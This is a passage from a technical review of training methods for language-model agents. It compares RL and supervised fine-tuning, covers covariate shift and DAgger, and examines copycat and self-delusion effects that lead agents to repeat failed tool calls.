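RL also had an advantage in its training material because the model could try again after the verifier rejected an answer. RL improved the card score under the changed rule by 5.99 points with ten attempts allowed, compared with 0.48 points with one. Both runs used the same objective and computing budget.

### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* whether earlier comparisons had given SFT too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, covering science, planning, several languages and everyday physical reasoning. During RL, the model wrote eight answers to each problem. The first SFT runs used one correct answer per problem, and later runs used as many answers as RL did.

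| Training | Average over the 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8 |
| RL | 43.8 |
| SFT, one correct answer per problem | 34.9 to 40.1 |
| SFT, same number of answers as RL | 36.7 to 44.4 |

The ranges reflect who wrote the answers. Both low figures come from data written entirely by a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and both high figures come from mixtures written mostly by the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that RL had already trained. The larger datasets had about 138,000 answers. Some 98,000 of these were wrong, and SFT trained the model to copy them as if they were right. Hou and colleagues suspect that the wrong answers helped because they contain correct intermediate steps. Training repeatedly on a smaller set of answers, with the same total computation, gave worse results, so the variety of answers seems to matter more than the amount of training.

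Hou and colleagues also examined what the extra answers added. They used another language model to label the solution methods, and it identified 138, many of them rare. When they left the rare methods out of the training data, the model used them in only 40 correct answers on one general benchmark, compared with 108 for a model trained on ordinary data. They prove a matching result for a one-layer model, in which SFT carries over to new problems if the required method is common enough in training and can fail if it is too rare. The price example is quite similar, with turning back as the rare method.

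The 44.4 is best read as a tie with RL. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4 from the test questions, and Hou and colleagues didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best SFT mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5.

The size of the original gap is also doubtful. With one answer per problem, the best SFT model trailed RL by 3.7 points on average, and two related benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, account for nearly all of that gap. Some SFT models scored about 1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, whose questions offer up to ten options, so random guessing would have scored far higher. Those models probably gave answers in a form the scoring program couldn't parse, so some of the apparent failure to generalise may be due to formatting.

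The objective may matter less than the data, but these experiments still relied on RL to get the good data. The best SFT data came from an RL-trained model, as did the written reasoning in Lin and colleagues' demonstrations. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, also focuses on the data and tries to close the gap between RL and SFT by filtering what SFT trains on.

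*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, reports that SFT before RL helps in some studies and hurts in others. It also describes work that found that some published improvements over plain SFT followed by RL came from bugs in the training software.

### The same question for agents

Hou and colleagues' benchmarks consist of questions, with no environment where a command can fail. The closest comparison for agents is a set of controls in which Liu and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the objective. Each pipeline's first stage used the same pairs of one expert action and one model action, and the same imitation and RL stages followed.

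| Objective in the first stage | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No first stage | 39.53 | 30.52 |
| SFT on the expert's choice | 37.73 | 30.10 |
| Direct preference optimization | 41.40 | 33.56 |
| RL without written reasoning | 38.47 | 28.12 |
| RL with written reasoning | 42.80 | 34.63 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the expert's choice gained nothing from the pairs. Direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, gained about 2 and 3 points over having no first stage. This suggests that the objective made the difference, since the rejected action was available to both methods but only direct preference optimization included it in the loss. Reinforcement learning (RL) did best, but it lost its advantage when the model had to choose without reasoning first, so rewarding the right choice wasn't enough by itself.

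On ALFWorld the differences were smaller, and in unfamiliar rooms the SFT version scored slightly higher than the full method (92.78 versus 91.54 per cent). The published error bars come from repeated evaluations, so gaps of a point or two could easily change with another training run. All of these scores measure success or partial progress on the task, not how often an agent noticed that a price was too high or that its last command had failed.

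## What happens after the first mistake: covariate shift and its correction

An imitation-trained agent is more likely to make another mistake after its first one takes it into a state the expert never reached. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) described these errors as compounding and proved a bound, quadratic in the task's length, on the resulting loss in performance.

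### How a 1 per cent error rate can waste a fifth of a run

Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 means a wasted step. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the agent's action at step $t$ differs from the expert's in the states the expert reaches, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over all steps. Until its first departure from the expert, the agent has only been in the expert's states, so the probability that this departure comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. In the worst case, the agent wastes that step and every later one, $T - t + 1$ in all. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

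$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \le T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t = T^2 \epsilon$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi^*$ the expert's.

For $T = 50$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 25 wasted steps. The actual number depends on what the agent does after an error. If it repairs each error at once, it wastes $50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ steps on average. If it never repairs the first one, step $t$ is wasted whenever an error has occurred at or before $t$, and the expected number is

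$$\sum_{t=1}^{50} \left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 10.9$$

About 40 per cent of runs contain an error, and those runs waste 28 steps on average. The cloth run wasted 42, from step 9 to step 50. In a 100-step task, the average over all runs would be 1 wasted step with repairs and about 37 without.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that quadratic growth does occur. One of their examples is a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. Their formula gives 9.4 mistakes for the same $T$ and $\epsilon$, the number expected if an error makes every later prediction wrong until a second error happens to cancel it.

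They also prove a smaller bound on the extra cost, $uT\epsilon$, for an agent whose error rate is $\epsilon$ in the states it reaches itself. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A failed put command in ALFWorld changes nothing, so an agent can learn to recover from it, and an expert who took over at step 10 of the cloth run would have lost one step. Buying the wrong shirt ends the WebShop episode, so not even an expert can recover, and the agent has to avoid the error before it clicks.

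### Covariate shift without mismatch, and mismatch without covariate shift

Covariate shift concerns whole distributions of states, while state mismatch concerns a single action. They often occur together, but either can occur alone.

Suppose a shopping agent writes clumsier queries than the human workers did and lands on results pages that none of them saw. It opens the page for a 45-dollar shirt, compares the page with the request, and buys the right item. The agent's states have shifted from those the workers saw, but the conditions for each of its actions were still met.

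Suppose a demonstrator never looks at prices and overspends on one purchase in twenty, and the developer trains on all the recordings, including the bad ones. A perfect copy reaches the same states as often as the demonstrator does, so there is no covariate shift, but it still overspends on one purchase in twenty.

In the cloth run, the mismatch may have come before any covariate shift. Standing at the sink with a clean cloth is a fairly ordinary state for a cleaning task, so the agent could easily have made the error at step 9 in a state familiar from training. The state at step 10 had a failed put command in its history and may have been rare or absent in the expert data. Training on more of the agent's own states would mainly help with step 10.

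### The argument that cloning need not compound

A theorem from 2024 seems to contradict the quadratic bound. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate it for models that predict one token at a time, and the same argument covers behavioural cloning. It assumes that the developer has $n$ independent, complete expert runs, that training finds the policy with the lowest log loss, and that the expert's own policy belongs to the set $\Pi$ of policies the model can represent. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

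$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi| / \delta)}{n}$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set, and $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, which measures how different two probability distributions are, in this case distributions over whole runs. If each run gets a score between 0 and 1, the agent's average score is at most $D_H$ below the expert's. The number of steps doesn't appear anywhere, so the guarantee is "horizon-independent", provided $\Pi$ doesn't grow with the length of the task.

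Suppose there are a million possible policies and 1,000 demonstrations, with $\delta = 0.05$. The bound is then 0.034, and the agent's average score is at most 0.18 below the expert's, whether the task has 50 steps or 500. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the probability that the agent departs from the expert at any point in a run is also at most 0.034.

The two results are compatible because Ross and Bagnell keep the error rate per step constant as the task gets longer, while the newer theorem keeps the number of demonstrations constant, and longer demonstrations contain more labelled steps. To stay within 0.034 per run, the agent can make an error on about 0.07 per cent of steps in a 50-step task, but on only 0.007 per cent in a 500-step task. The measure of loss also differs. When a run can only succeed or fail, errors can't cause more runs to fail than the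 share that contain an error, which was 40 per cent in the earlier example.

The theorem limits how often an agent first goes wrong, so it applies even to agents that can't recover, but it guarantees nothing about what they do after a mistake. An agent that repeats its first failed command until time runs out can satisfy the bound if it rarely fails. Liu and colleagues' imitation-trained agent failed in 14 per cent of ALFWorld tasks even in familiar rooms, so its behaviour after an error still matters.

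The assumption about $\Pi$ is the most doubtful one for language-model agents. Rohatgi and colleagues note that it can fail when a weak student copies a powerful teacher or when a policy has less information than the expert. Many of these agents fit one or both descriptions. WebShop's models read stripped-down versions of the pages that the human workers used, and some ALFWorld agents have only two steps of history. In such cases, the agent's squared distance from the expert can exceed that of the best policy in $\Pi$ by a factor proportional to the number of steps.

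*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that writes sequences of 100 binary digits and has one adjustable number, $\theta$, between 0 and 1. In 99 per cent of cases the digits should be fair coin flips, and $\theta = 0$ produces exactly that. In the other 1 per cent, the context calls for 100 ones in a row, which the model has almost no chance of writing at any value of $\theta$.

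Setting $\theta = 1$ raises the probability of each of those ones from 0.5 to 0.73, which reduces the average loss by 0.38 nats. It also biases the coin flips to 0.525, but this adds only 0.12 nats. Maximum likelihood therefore gives $\theta = 1$, even with unlimited data, although this distorts the model's predictions for 99 per cent of the sequences and only slightly improves those for the other 1 per cent, which are still wrong.

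Covariate shift doesn't cause this error, since the model's earlier digits don't affect its later ones, so collecting labels in the agent's own states wouldn't fix it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that adds up losses step by step can run into the same linear growth, including those used when an expert labels the learner's states. For simple models of this type, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that reduces the factor to the square root of the length. They also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm restricted to such models can do better in general. These worst-case results for simple models don't predict how much a fine-tuned language model would lose.

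### How DAgger collects the missing labels

Ross and colleagues' own remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It gets the expert's advice in the states the agent actually reaches:

1. Train an agent on the expert's runs by ordinary behavioural cloning.
2. Let the agent act, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to the existing data.
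5. Train a new agent on all the data, and go back to step 2.

After several rounds, the developer keeps the agent that does best on validation tasks. In the cloth run, the expert would see the failed put command and the reply "Nothing happens.", and might answer "go to cabinet 1". The agent's mistake enters the dataset as part of the state, but the developer never trains the model to copy it.

In early rounds, the agent may be so poor that most of the states it reaches are useless. DAgger therefore lets the expert take some of the actions, with a probability $\beta$ that usually falls from round to round. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains that the usual formula for this describes a random choice at each step between the expert's action and the agent's, although it looks like an average of the two policies.

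Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. The term $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy in the class could achieve on the states from all $N$ rounds. If the model can't imitate the expert in those states, $\epsilon_N$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In a racing game on a floating track, the cloned driver didn't improve with more laps of human driving. The laps were all very similar and had few examples of recovering from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the driver no longer fell off the track.

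In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the data never showed what to do right next to one. This closely resembles the cloth loop. DAgger largely fixed the problem by labelling the stuck positions. Letting the expert act part of the time gave slightly better results than having the learner play alone after the first round, with an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long. Ross and colleagues suggest that this is because the learner playing alone filled the dataset with near-copies of the same stuck position.

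The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy per character was 83.6 per cent for a program trained with the correct previous letter and 85.5 per cent with DAgger. The program's earlier output was only a small part of its input, so its mistakes changed little of that input. A language-model agent's mistakes probably change much more of its input, because its own actions and their results make up most of its history.

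### DAgger for software agents

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (May 2026) applied the method to agents that fix bugs in real code repositories. The agent reads a description of a problem, searches the files, edits the code and submits a patch, and tests check whether the patch works. The students were Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code.

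Before each turn, a random draw decides whether the teacher's or the student's action goes to the environment. The teacher supplies a label for every turn, including those the student takes. Li and colleagues ran five rounds of 512 tasks. The teacher took every turn in the first round, 80 per cent in the second and 60 per cent in the remaining three. The researchers also tried a variant in which the student acts alone for up to 40 turns and the teacher then finishes the task.

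The comparison includes GRPO and on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student takes every turn, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This table gives the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems whose descriptions and tests people have checked:

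| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT on successful teacher runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| DAgger, student first and then teacher | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger, random choice each turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

On 466 tasks, DAgger with a random choice each turn beat SFT by 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger one. If we treat the tasks as independent samples, these gaps are about 1.5 and 2.2 standard errors, so the result for the larger student is more convincing.

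The SFT and DAgger training sets also differed in size and filtering, as well as in the source of the states. SFT used the 684 teacher runs that passed the tests, while DAgger could use up to 2,560 runs and kept any that ended in a valid submission. Hou and colleagues' mathematics experiments suggest that extra data can help even when many of the answers are wrong. Li and colleagues partly address the difference in data by comparing the methods at equal numbers of training samples. At the larger budgets, the 4B DAgger agent reached 26 per cent on a 100-task subset, while SFT peaked at 20 per cent and then fell to 19.

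On-policy distillation is a better control because it used the same number of rounds, tasks per round and optimiser settings as DAgger. All its training states came from runs the student had controlled, whereas in DAgger the student took an average of only 28 per cent of turns. On-policy distillation still scored 3.9 and 3.6 points lower than DAgger, though it should have done at least as well if covariate shift were the whole problem. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a weak student's early runs fail before they reach anything useful, so the teacher ends up supervising hopeless situations. Part of DAgger's advantage therefore seems to come from the teacher keeping runs on course.

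Li and colleagues also measured the divergence between the 4B student's token probabilities and the teacher's in states the student had reached. With SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. They attribute the rise to covariate shift, which is plausible, but overfitting to a small set of runs could also cause it. Measuring the same divergence on new teacher runs would help distinguish these explanations, since overfitting should raise it there as well.

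### Whether DAgger reduced loops

Li and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, assign one main cause of failure to each unsolved task. A repetitive loop was the main cause in 30.5 per cent of SFT runs that ended without a submission, compared with 16.0 per cent of such runs by the original model. The two percentages have very different denominators, so they don't show that imitation nearly doubled the number of loops.

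| 4B agent | Runs with no submission (%) | Loops among those runs (%) | Loops among all runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.9 | 16.0 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 46.6 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
| SFT | 2.4 | 30.5 | 0.7 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.5 | 44.3 | 0.7 |
| DAgger, random choice each turn | 2.1 | 22.7 | 0.5 |

The last column is the product of the other two. By this count, SFT reduced loops about tenfold, mostly because the agent learned to finish and submit something. The cloth example lacked a comparison of the same model before and after imitation. This result is close to such a comparison, and it goes against the idea that imitation creates loops. DAgger's improvement over SFT is about one run in 466, which is too small to show that it prevents loops better.

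Even these numbers are rough. SFT's 2.4 per cent is only 11 runs. Li and colleagues also attribute 0.5 per cent of SFT's no-submission failures to making no edit, but a share that small requires at least 180 runs, so the breakdown must come from a larger or different set. The count also leaves out agents that looped for a while and then submitted a patch, and loops that the judge attributed to another cause, such as running out of context.

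DAgger had a larger effect on the patches that agents submitted. Syntax or runtime errors were the main cause of failure in about 15 per cent of all SFT runs and 11 per cent of DAgger runs. An agent can find many of these errors by running the code and reading the output, so the DAgger student may have learned to check its work more often. Or it may just have learned to write better code.

### A rival to self-critique, and its price

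DAgger is still imitation, with the same loss as behavioural cloning but different states. After a failed command, the label is the expert's next action and doesn't indicate that repeating the command would be worse. In Li and colleagues' version, a teacher's turn can include written reasoning, so the student may learn to write that a command has failed. But it learns this by copying, and the training doesn't check whether the statement is true.

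Even so, these labels can supply much of the contrast that ordinary demonstrations lack, because they pair the state after a failure with a different action. If that is enough to make an agent change course, it doesn't need separate self-critique training for this purpose. A fair test of self-critique would therefore compare it with both DAgger, using the same student and expert, and SFT on a fixed set of demonstrations. Li and colleagues' baselines don't include a self-critique method.

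DAgger's main drawback is that it needs an expert who can give the right action in any state the agent reaches. Recorded demonstrations can't do this. The people who recorded WebShop's demonstrations would have to return to label pages from searches they never made. ScienceWorld's hand-written programs each follow a standard method, and might not specify what to do after an agent has left the stove on and gone elsewhere. DAgger is easier to use in ALFWorld because Shridhar and colleagues wrote a rule-based expert that reads the game state, and they used it for DAgger-style training.

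When the teacher is a model, DAgger may not take much more work than SFT. Li and colleagues' teacher attempted all 2,338 training tasks to produce the 684 successful runs for SFT, and it labelled 2,560 runs for DAgger. The teacher only has to return text, so a developer can use a commercial model whose token probabilities aren't available, whereas on-policy distillation needs those probabilities.

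The value of asking an expert also depends on how one counts the expert's labels. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) acknowledges that no interactive method can improve on behavioural cloning in the worst case if one counts complete labelled runs. It instead counts individual labelled states, and proposes an algorithm that asks the expert about one state at a time from the learner's runs. Under this measure, interaction needs fewer labels than cloning as long as the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss, a condition that fits failed put commands much better than purchases.

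A developer without a stronger model can sometimes use the student itself as the expert by giving it hints. In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-70B. They ran the agent, looked for common mistakes, and wrote a short hint for each kind. A script or another model found the states where the mistake occurred and inserted the hint, and the same Llama model then produced a corrected action. They then trained the agent to give that response without the hint. After three rounds of feedback, the agent made fewer errors on ToolQA, a test of tool use and question answering, than the original model did when its prompt included instructions and examples for the right type of task. With that help, the original model had already succeeded on 96.9 per cent of tasks. The method still needs a person to recognise the mistakes.

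An expert's labels can also mislead the student when they depend on information the student lacks. Ross and colleagues' expert for *Super Mario Bros.* was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. A similar planner for ALFWorld would have access to the mug's location in the closed microwave, and would label the first state "go to microwave 1". The text doesn't show where the mug is, so the student would learn to guess a likely location when it should learn to search. More labels of this kind wouldn't help, because the student's input would still lack the information behind the expert's choice.

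## Copying from the history: why a failed action gets repeated

DAgger adds labels for the states an agent reaches after a mistake. Those states contain the text of the failed command, which may itself make a model more likely to write the command again. If so, an agent could loop even after training on many failures.

### The copycat problem

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then presses the throttle in every frame. An agent that ignores the light and repeats the expert's previous action is right in every frame except the one where the expert switches. In a recording of 200 frames, giving the previous action a probability of 0.995 results in an average loss of only 0.031 nats per frame. When the agent drives,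 the previous action is its own, so it keeps braking indefinitely, even after the light turns green.

This shortcut works only when the expert's consecutive actions are similar and the agent can work out the previous action from its input. Two successive camera frames are often enough, because they show whether the car has moved.

Wen and colleagues tested for this copying in clones, agents trained by imitation, that controlled six simulated robots using current and previous joint positions. They trained a small network to predict the next action of each clone and expert from its last nine actions alone. If a clone relies on its past actions more than the expert does, its actions should be easier to predict, and they were for all six robots. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the mean squared prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. Clones that were more predictable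 relative to their experts also tended to earn less reward, and some clones for HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started moving.

As a remedy, they trained a second network to recover the previous action from the agent's internal features, and trained the agent to defeat it. The second network also received the correct next action, so the agent had no reason to discard information it needed for predicting that action. The full method also limits how much information the features can carry. The table shows the average reward for three of the robots:

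| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, current positions only | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Cloning, current and previous positions | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| The same, with Wen and colleagues' remedy | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 1,000 expert queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

Still, even the plain clones did better on five of the six robots when they had the previous positions, because one set of positions doesn't show how fast a robot is moving.

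The copycat problem describes steering and braking better than household commands. In the ALFWorld walkthrough with the bathtub basin, none of the nine commands repeats the one before, so the imitation loss would heavily penalise an agent that copied its previous command. Cloning on such data should discourage exact repetition, at least in states like those the expert visited.

### Causal confusion

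The copycat problem is a special case of causal confusion, in which a clone bases its actions on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It has a low loss on the recordings, but on the road the light stays off until the model brakes, so it doesn't brake for pedestrians. A model trained with the dashboard hidden has to rely on the view of the road, and drives well.

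More input can therefore make a clone worse, and the usual check on held-out demonstrations won't reveal it. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model drove a car in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Giving the model the car's past positions improved its perplexity on held-out demonstrations from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower is better), but the car covered about half the distance and had 6.49 collisions on average, up from 3.38. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) points out that this isn't overfitting, since the loss is low on both the training and the validation data. Similarly, a low validation loss doesn't show that a cloned language agent uses the environment's replies.

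Researchers disagree about whether this problem is separate from covariate shift. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that at least one earlier work attributes the failures to covariate shift caused by feedback. The two descriptions are compatible, because relying on the brake light does no harm in the expert's states but works very badly in the clone's. Asking an expert to label the clone's own states, as DAgger does, would break the link between the light and the braking.

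### Treating one's own action as evidence

An agent can also become more confident in an action just by taking it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that a prize follows whenever the expert opens a box. When the model then has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

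A second example shows how this leads to repetition. A gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is best, and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Let $\theta$ be the best arm, $a$ the arm pulled and $o$ the result. Someone watching the expert should update by

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

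The middle factor accounts for what the expert's choice reveals about the best arm. When the model chooses without access to $\theta$, its choice reveals nothing about the best arm, so the model should leave this factor out, but an ordinary sequence model keeps it.

Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Its initial belief that arm 3 is best was 0.2. With the middle factor left out, the belief falls to

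$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 4 \times 0.75} \approx 0.08$$

With the factor kept in, it rises to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A losing pull is 3 to 1 evidence against arm 3, but the model treats its own choice of arm 3 as 6 to 1 evidence in favour. After five losing pulls in a row, its belief in arm 3 reaches 0.89. In one simulated run from Ortega and colleagues, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although arm 1 was the best arm.

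More demonstrations don't remove this error, because they all come from an expert who knew $\theta$. Ortega and colleagues' remedy resembles DAgger in that the model acts and an expert who knows $\theta$ says what the expert would have done. Developers therefore have a reason to collect these labels even if they have unlimited demonstrations.

The effect is negligible when observations reveal what the expert knew. In ALFWorld, an agent that opens a microwave and finds it empty has learned what it needs to know, but the reply "Nothing happens." is much vaguer. An expert typically writes "put cloth 1 in/on cabinet 1" when standing at an open cabinet, so a model could treat its own put command as evidence that it is at an open cabinet. The reply should outweigh this evidence, but a model trained on demonstrations without failures has had little opportunity to learn how much weight to give the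 reply. If this explanation is right, the lack of failures in the demonstrations and copying from the history would both contribute to the same loop. Nobody seems to have tested this in ALFWorld.

### How a failure record changes the next call

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how recording a failure affects six instruction-tuned language models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models worked in ToolShed, a simulated office with twelve tools for jobs such as finding contacts and sending messages. A script broke correct tool calls in one of eight ways, such as changing the tool name `find_contact` to `find_contacts`. Scripting the errors let Gumaan compare the models on the same calls, since larger models would otherwise have made rarer and harder mistakes.

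Let $C$ be the context before the attempt, $a^\times$ the failing call and $o^\times$ the error message. The corrective gain is

$$G = \log \pi(a^\times \mid C) - \log \pi(a^\times \mid C, a^\times, o^\times)$$

A positive $G$ means that the record of the failure makes the model less likely to write the call again, which is presumably why developers include that record. $G$ was negative for all six models, with an average of −17.38 nats, and for at least 90 per cent of the individual calls in each model.

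To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, $o^\varnothing$, which only acknowledges the call. This splits the change into two parts:

$$-G = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a^\times \mid C, a^\times, o^\varnothing)}{\pi(a^\times \mid C)}}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a^\times \mid C, a^\times, o^\times)}{\pi(a^\times \mid C, a^\times, o^\varnothing)}}_{\text{meaning}}$$

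The copying term is the effect of having the call in the context, and the meaning term is the additional effect of learning that it failed. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest of the six, the copying term is 11.67 and the meaning term 2.24, so

$$G = -(11.67 + 2.24) = -13.91$$

Having the call in the context multiplies the probability of repeating it by $e^{11.67}$, or about 117,000. The error message should lower that probability, but instead multiplies it by another 9.4. The total factor of 1.1 million is spread over a call of about 20 tokens, so each token becomes roughly twice as likely on average.

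Copying accounts for 84 per cent of the change in this model and 83 per cent overall. Two other measures are easier to interpret. The first is the probability of the failed call among four candidates, the others being the correct call and two other wrong ones. The second is how often the model would repeat the failed call word for word if it always chose the most likely token.

| Model | Copying (nats) | Meaning (nats) | Probability before | Probability after | Word-for-word repeats after (%) |
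|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 21.69 | 2.23 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 16.08 | 2.54 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.91 | 4.00 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.25 | 2.78 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.42 | 3.26 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11.67 | 2.24 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27 |

On average, the probability rises from 0.06 to 0.54, and word-for-word repeats rise from 0 to 19 per cent. Nearly all of those repeats come from the SmolLM2 family. The failed call also becomes far more likely for the other three models, but they would still write a different call, except in a few cases for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

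Gumaan also varied the error message. Cutting it to a category name or adding a hint about the correct argument made no measurable difference. Quoting the failed call in the message, as many programs do, made a repeat 0.71 nats more likely. Repeating a failed call also made another repeat more likely, by 3.33 nats after two failures and 4.03 nats after three, compared with after one.

Three of the models were also tested on repairing short Python programs, with real error messages. $G$ was again about −1 nat per token. Here the error messages did make a repeat less likely, but copying had a larger effect, by a median ratio of about 61 to 1.

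### Four remedies

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 ToolShed tasks, with up to six steps each, always choosing its most likely token. The following table compares several ways of handling a failure:

| After a failure | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failed call (%) | Runs that end in a loop (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and its error message | 31 | 29 | 42 |
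| Keep both and tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 24 | 17 | 58 |
| Describe the failure without quoting the call | 16 | 8 | 33 |
| Keep both and ban the failed call | 8 | 12 | 42 |
| Describe the failure and ban the failed call | 7 | 4 | 33 |
| Delete the failure | 80 | 67 | 33 |

The description names the tool and the type of error, such as a badly formatted argument, but leaves out the call. With scripted errors in the full set of models, using this description made a repeat 13.22 nats less likely, removing 76 per cent of the effect. In the free runs, repeats fell from 31 to 16 per cent, but with only 24 tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

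The ban works at the decoder, the program that picks each token. It blocks the last token of a failed call whenever the model has written the rest of that call. This clearly reduced repetition but solved no additional tasks. In one run, the model tried to write a file with a badly formed argument. When the ban stopped it from repeating the call, it kept the bad argument and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument.

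The instruction not to repeat made no measurable difference with scripted errors. In the free runs, the model solved 14 tasks with it, the best result in the table, and 10 without it. Gumaan has no explanation for the difference and argues that the instruction isn't a remedy for repetition. That is probably right given the scripted test, but a developer who mainly wanted to complete tasks would still use the instruction.

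Deleting the failure was the worst option because it puts the model back in the context where it made the mistake. A model that always picks the most likely token then makes the same mistake again. Random sampling would give it some chance of writing something else.

This result complicates the claim that feedback backfires. For the model's own mistakes, including the standard record of the failure reduced the share of failed calls that were repeats from 80 per cent to 31 per cent. The higher figure is what we would expect if the model, without a record, repeated its first error until it ran out of steps.

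The results with scripted errors show the opposite because those calls started out unlikely. None of the six models would have written any of them word for word before seeing them in the context, so copying could raise their probability a lot. But a call that the model has just chosen is already its most likely output. $G$ measures how strongly the model tends to copy the text of a failed call, but it doesn't predict how often an agent will repeat its own errors.

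### Evidence from larger models

The effect shrinks as models get larger within each family. A line fitted through Gumaan's six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan gives these numbers mainly to show that the extrapolation is unreliable.

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Some had nearly the opposite problem, often failing to repeat a call when they should have. After a temporary error such as a dropped connection, the right response was to send the same call again. Five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so in at most 37 per cent of cases, while the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, did so in 98 per cent. For most of these models, having the call in the context was clearly not enough to make them repeat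 it.

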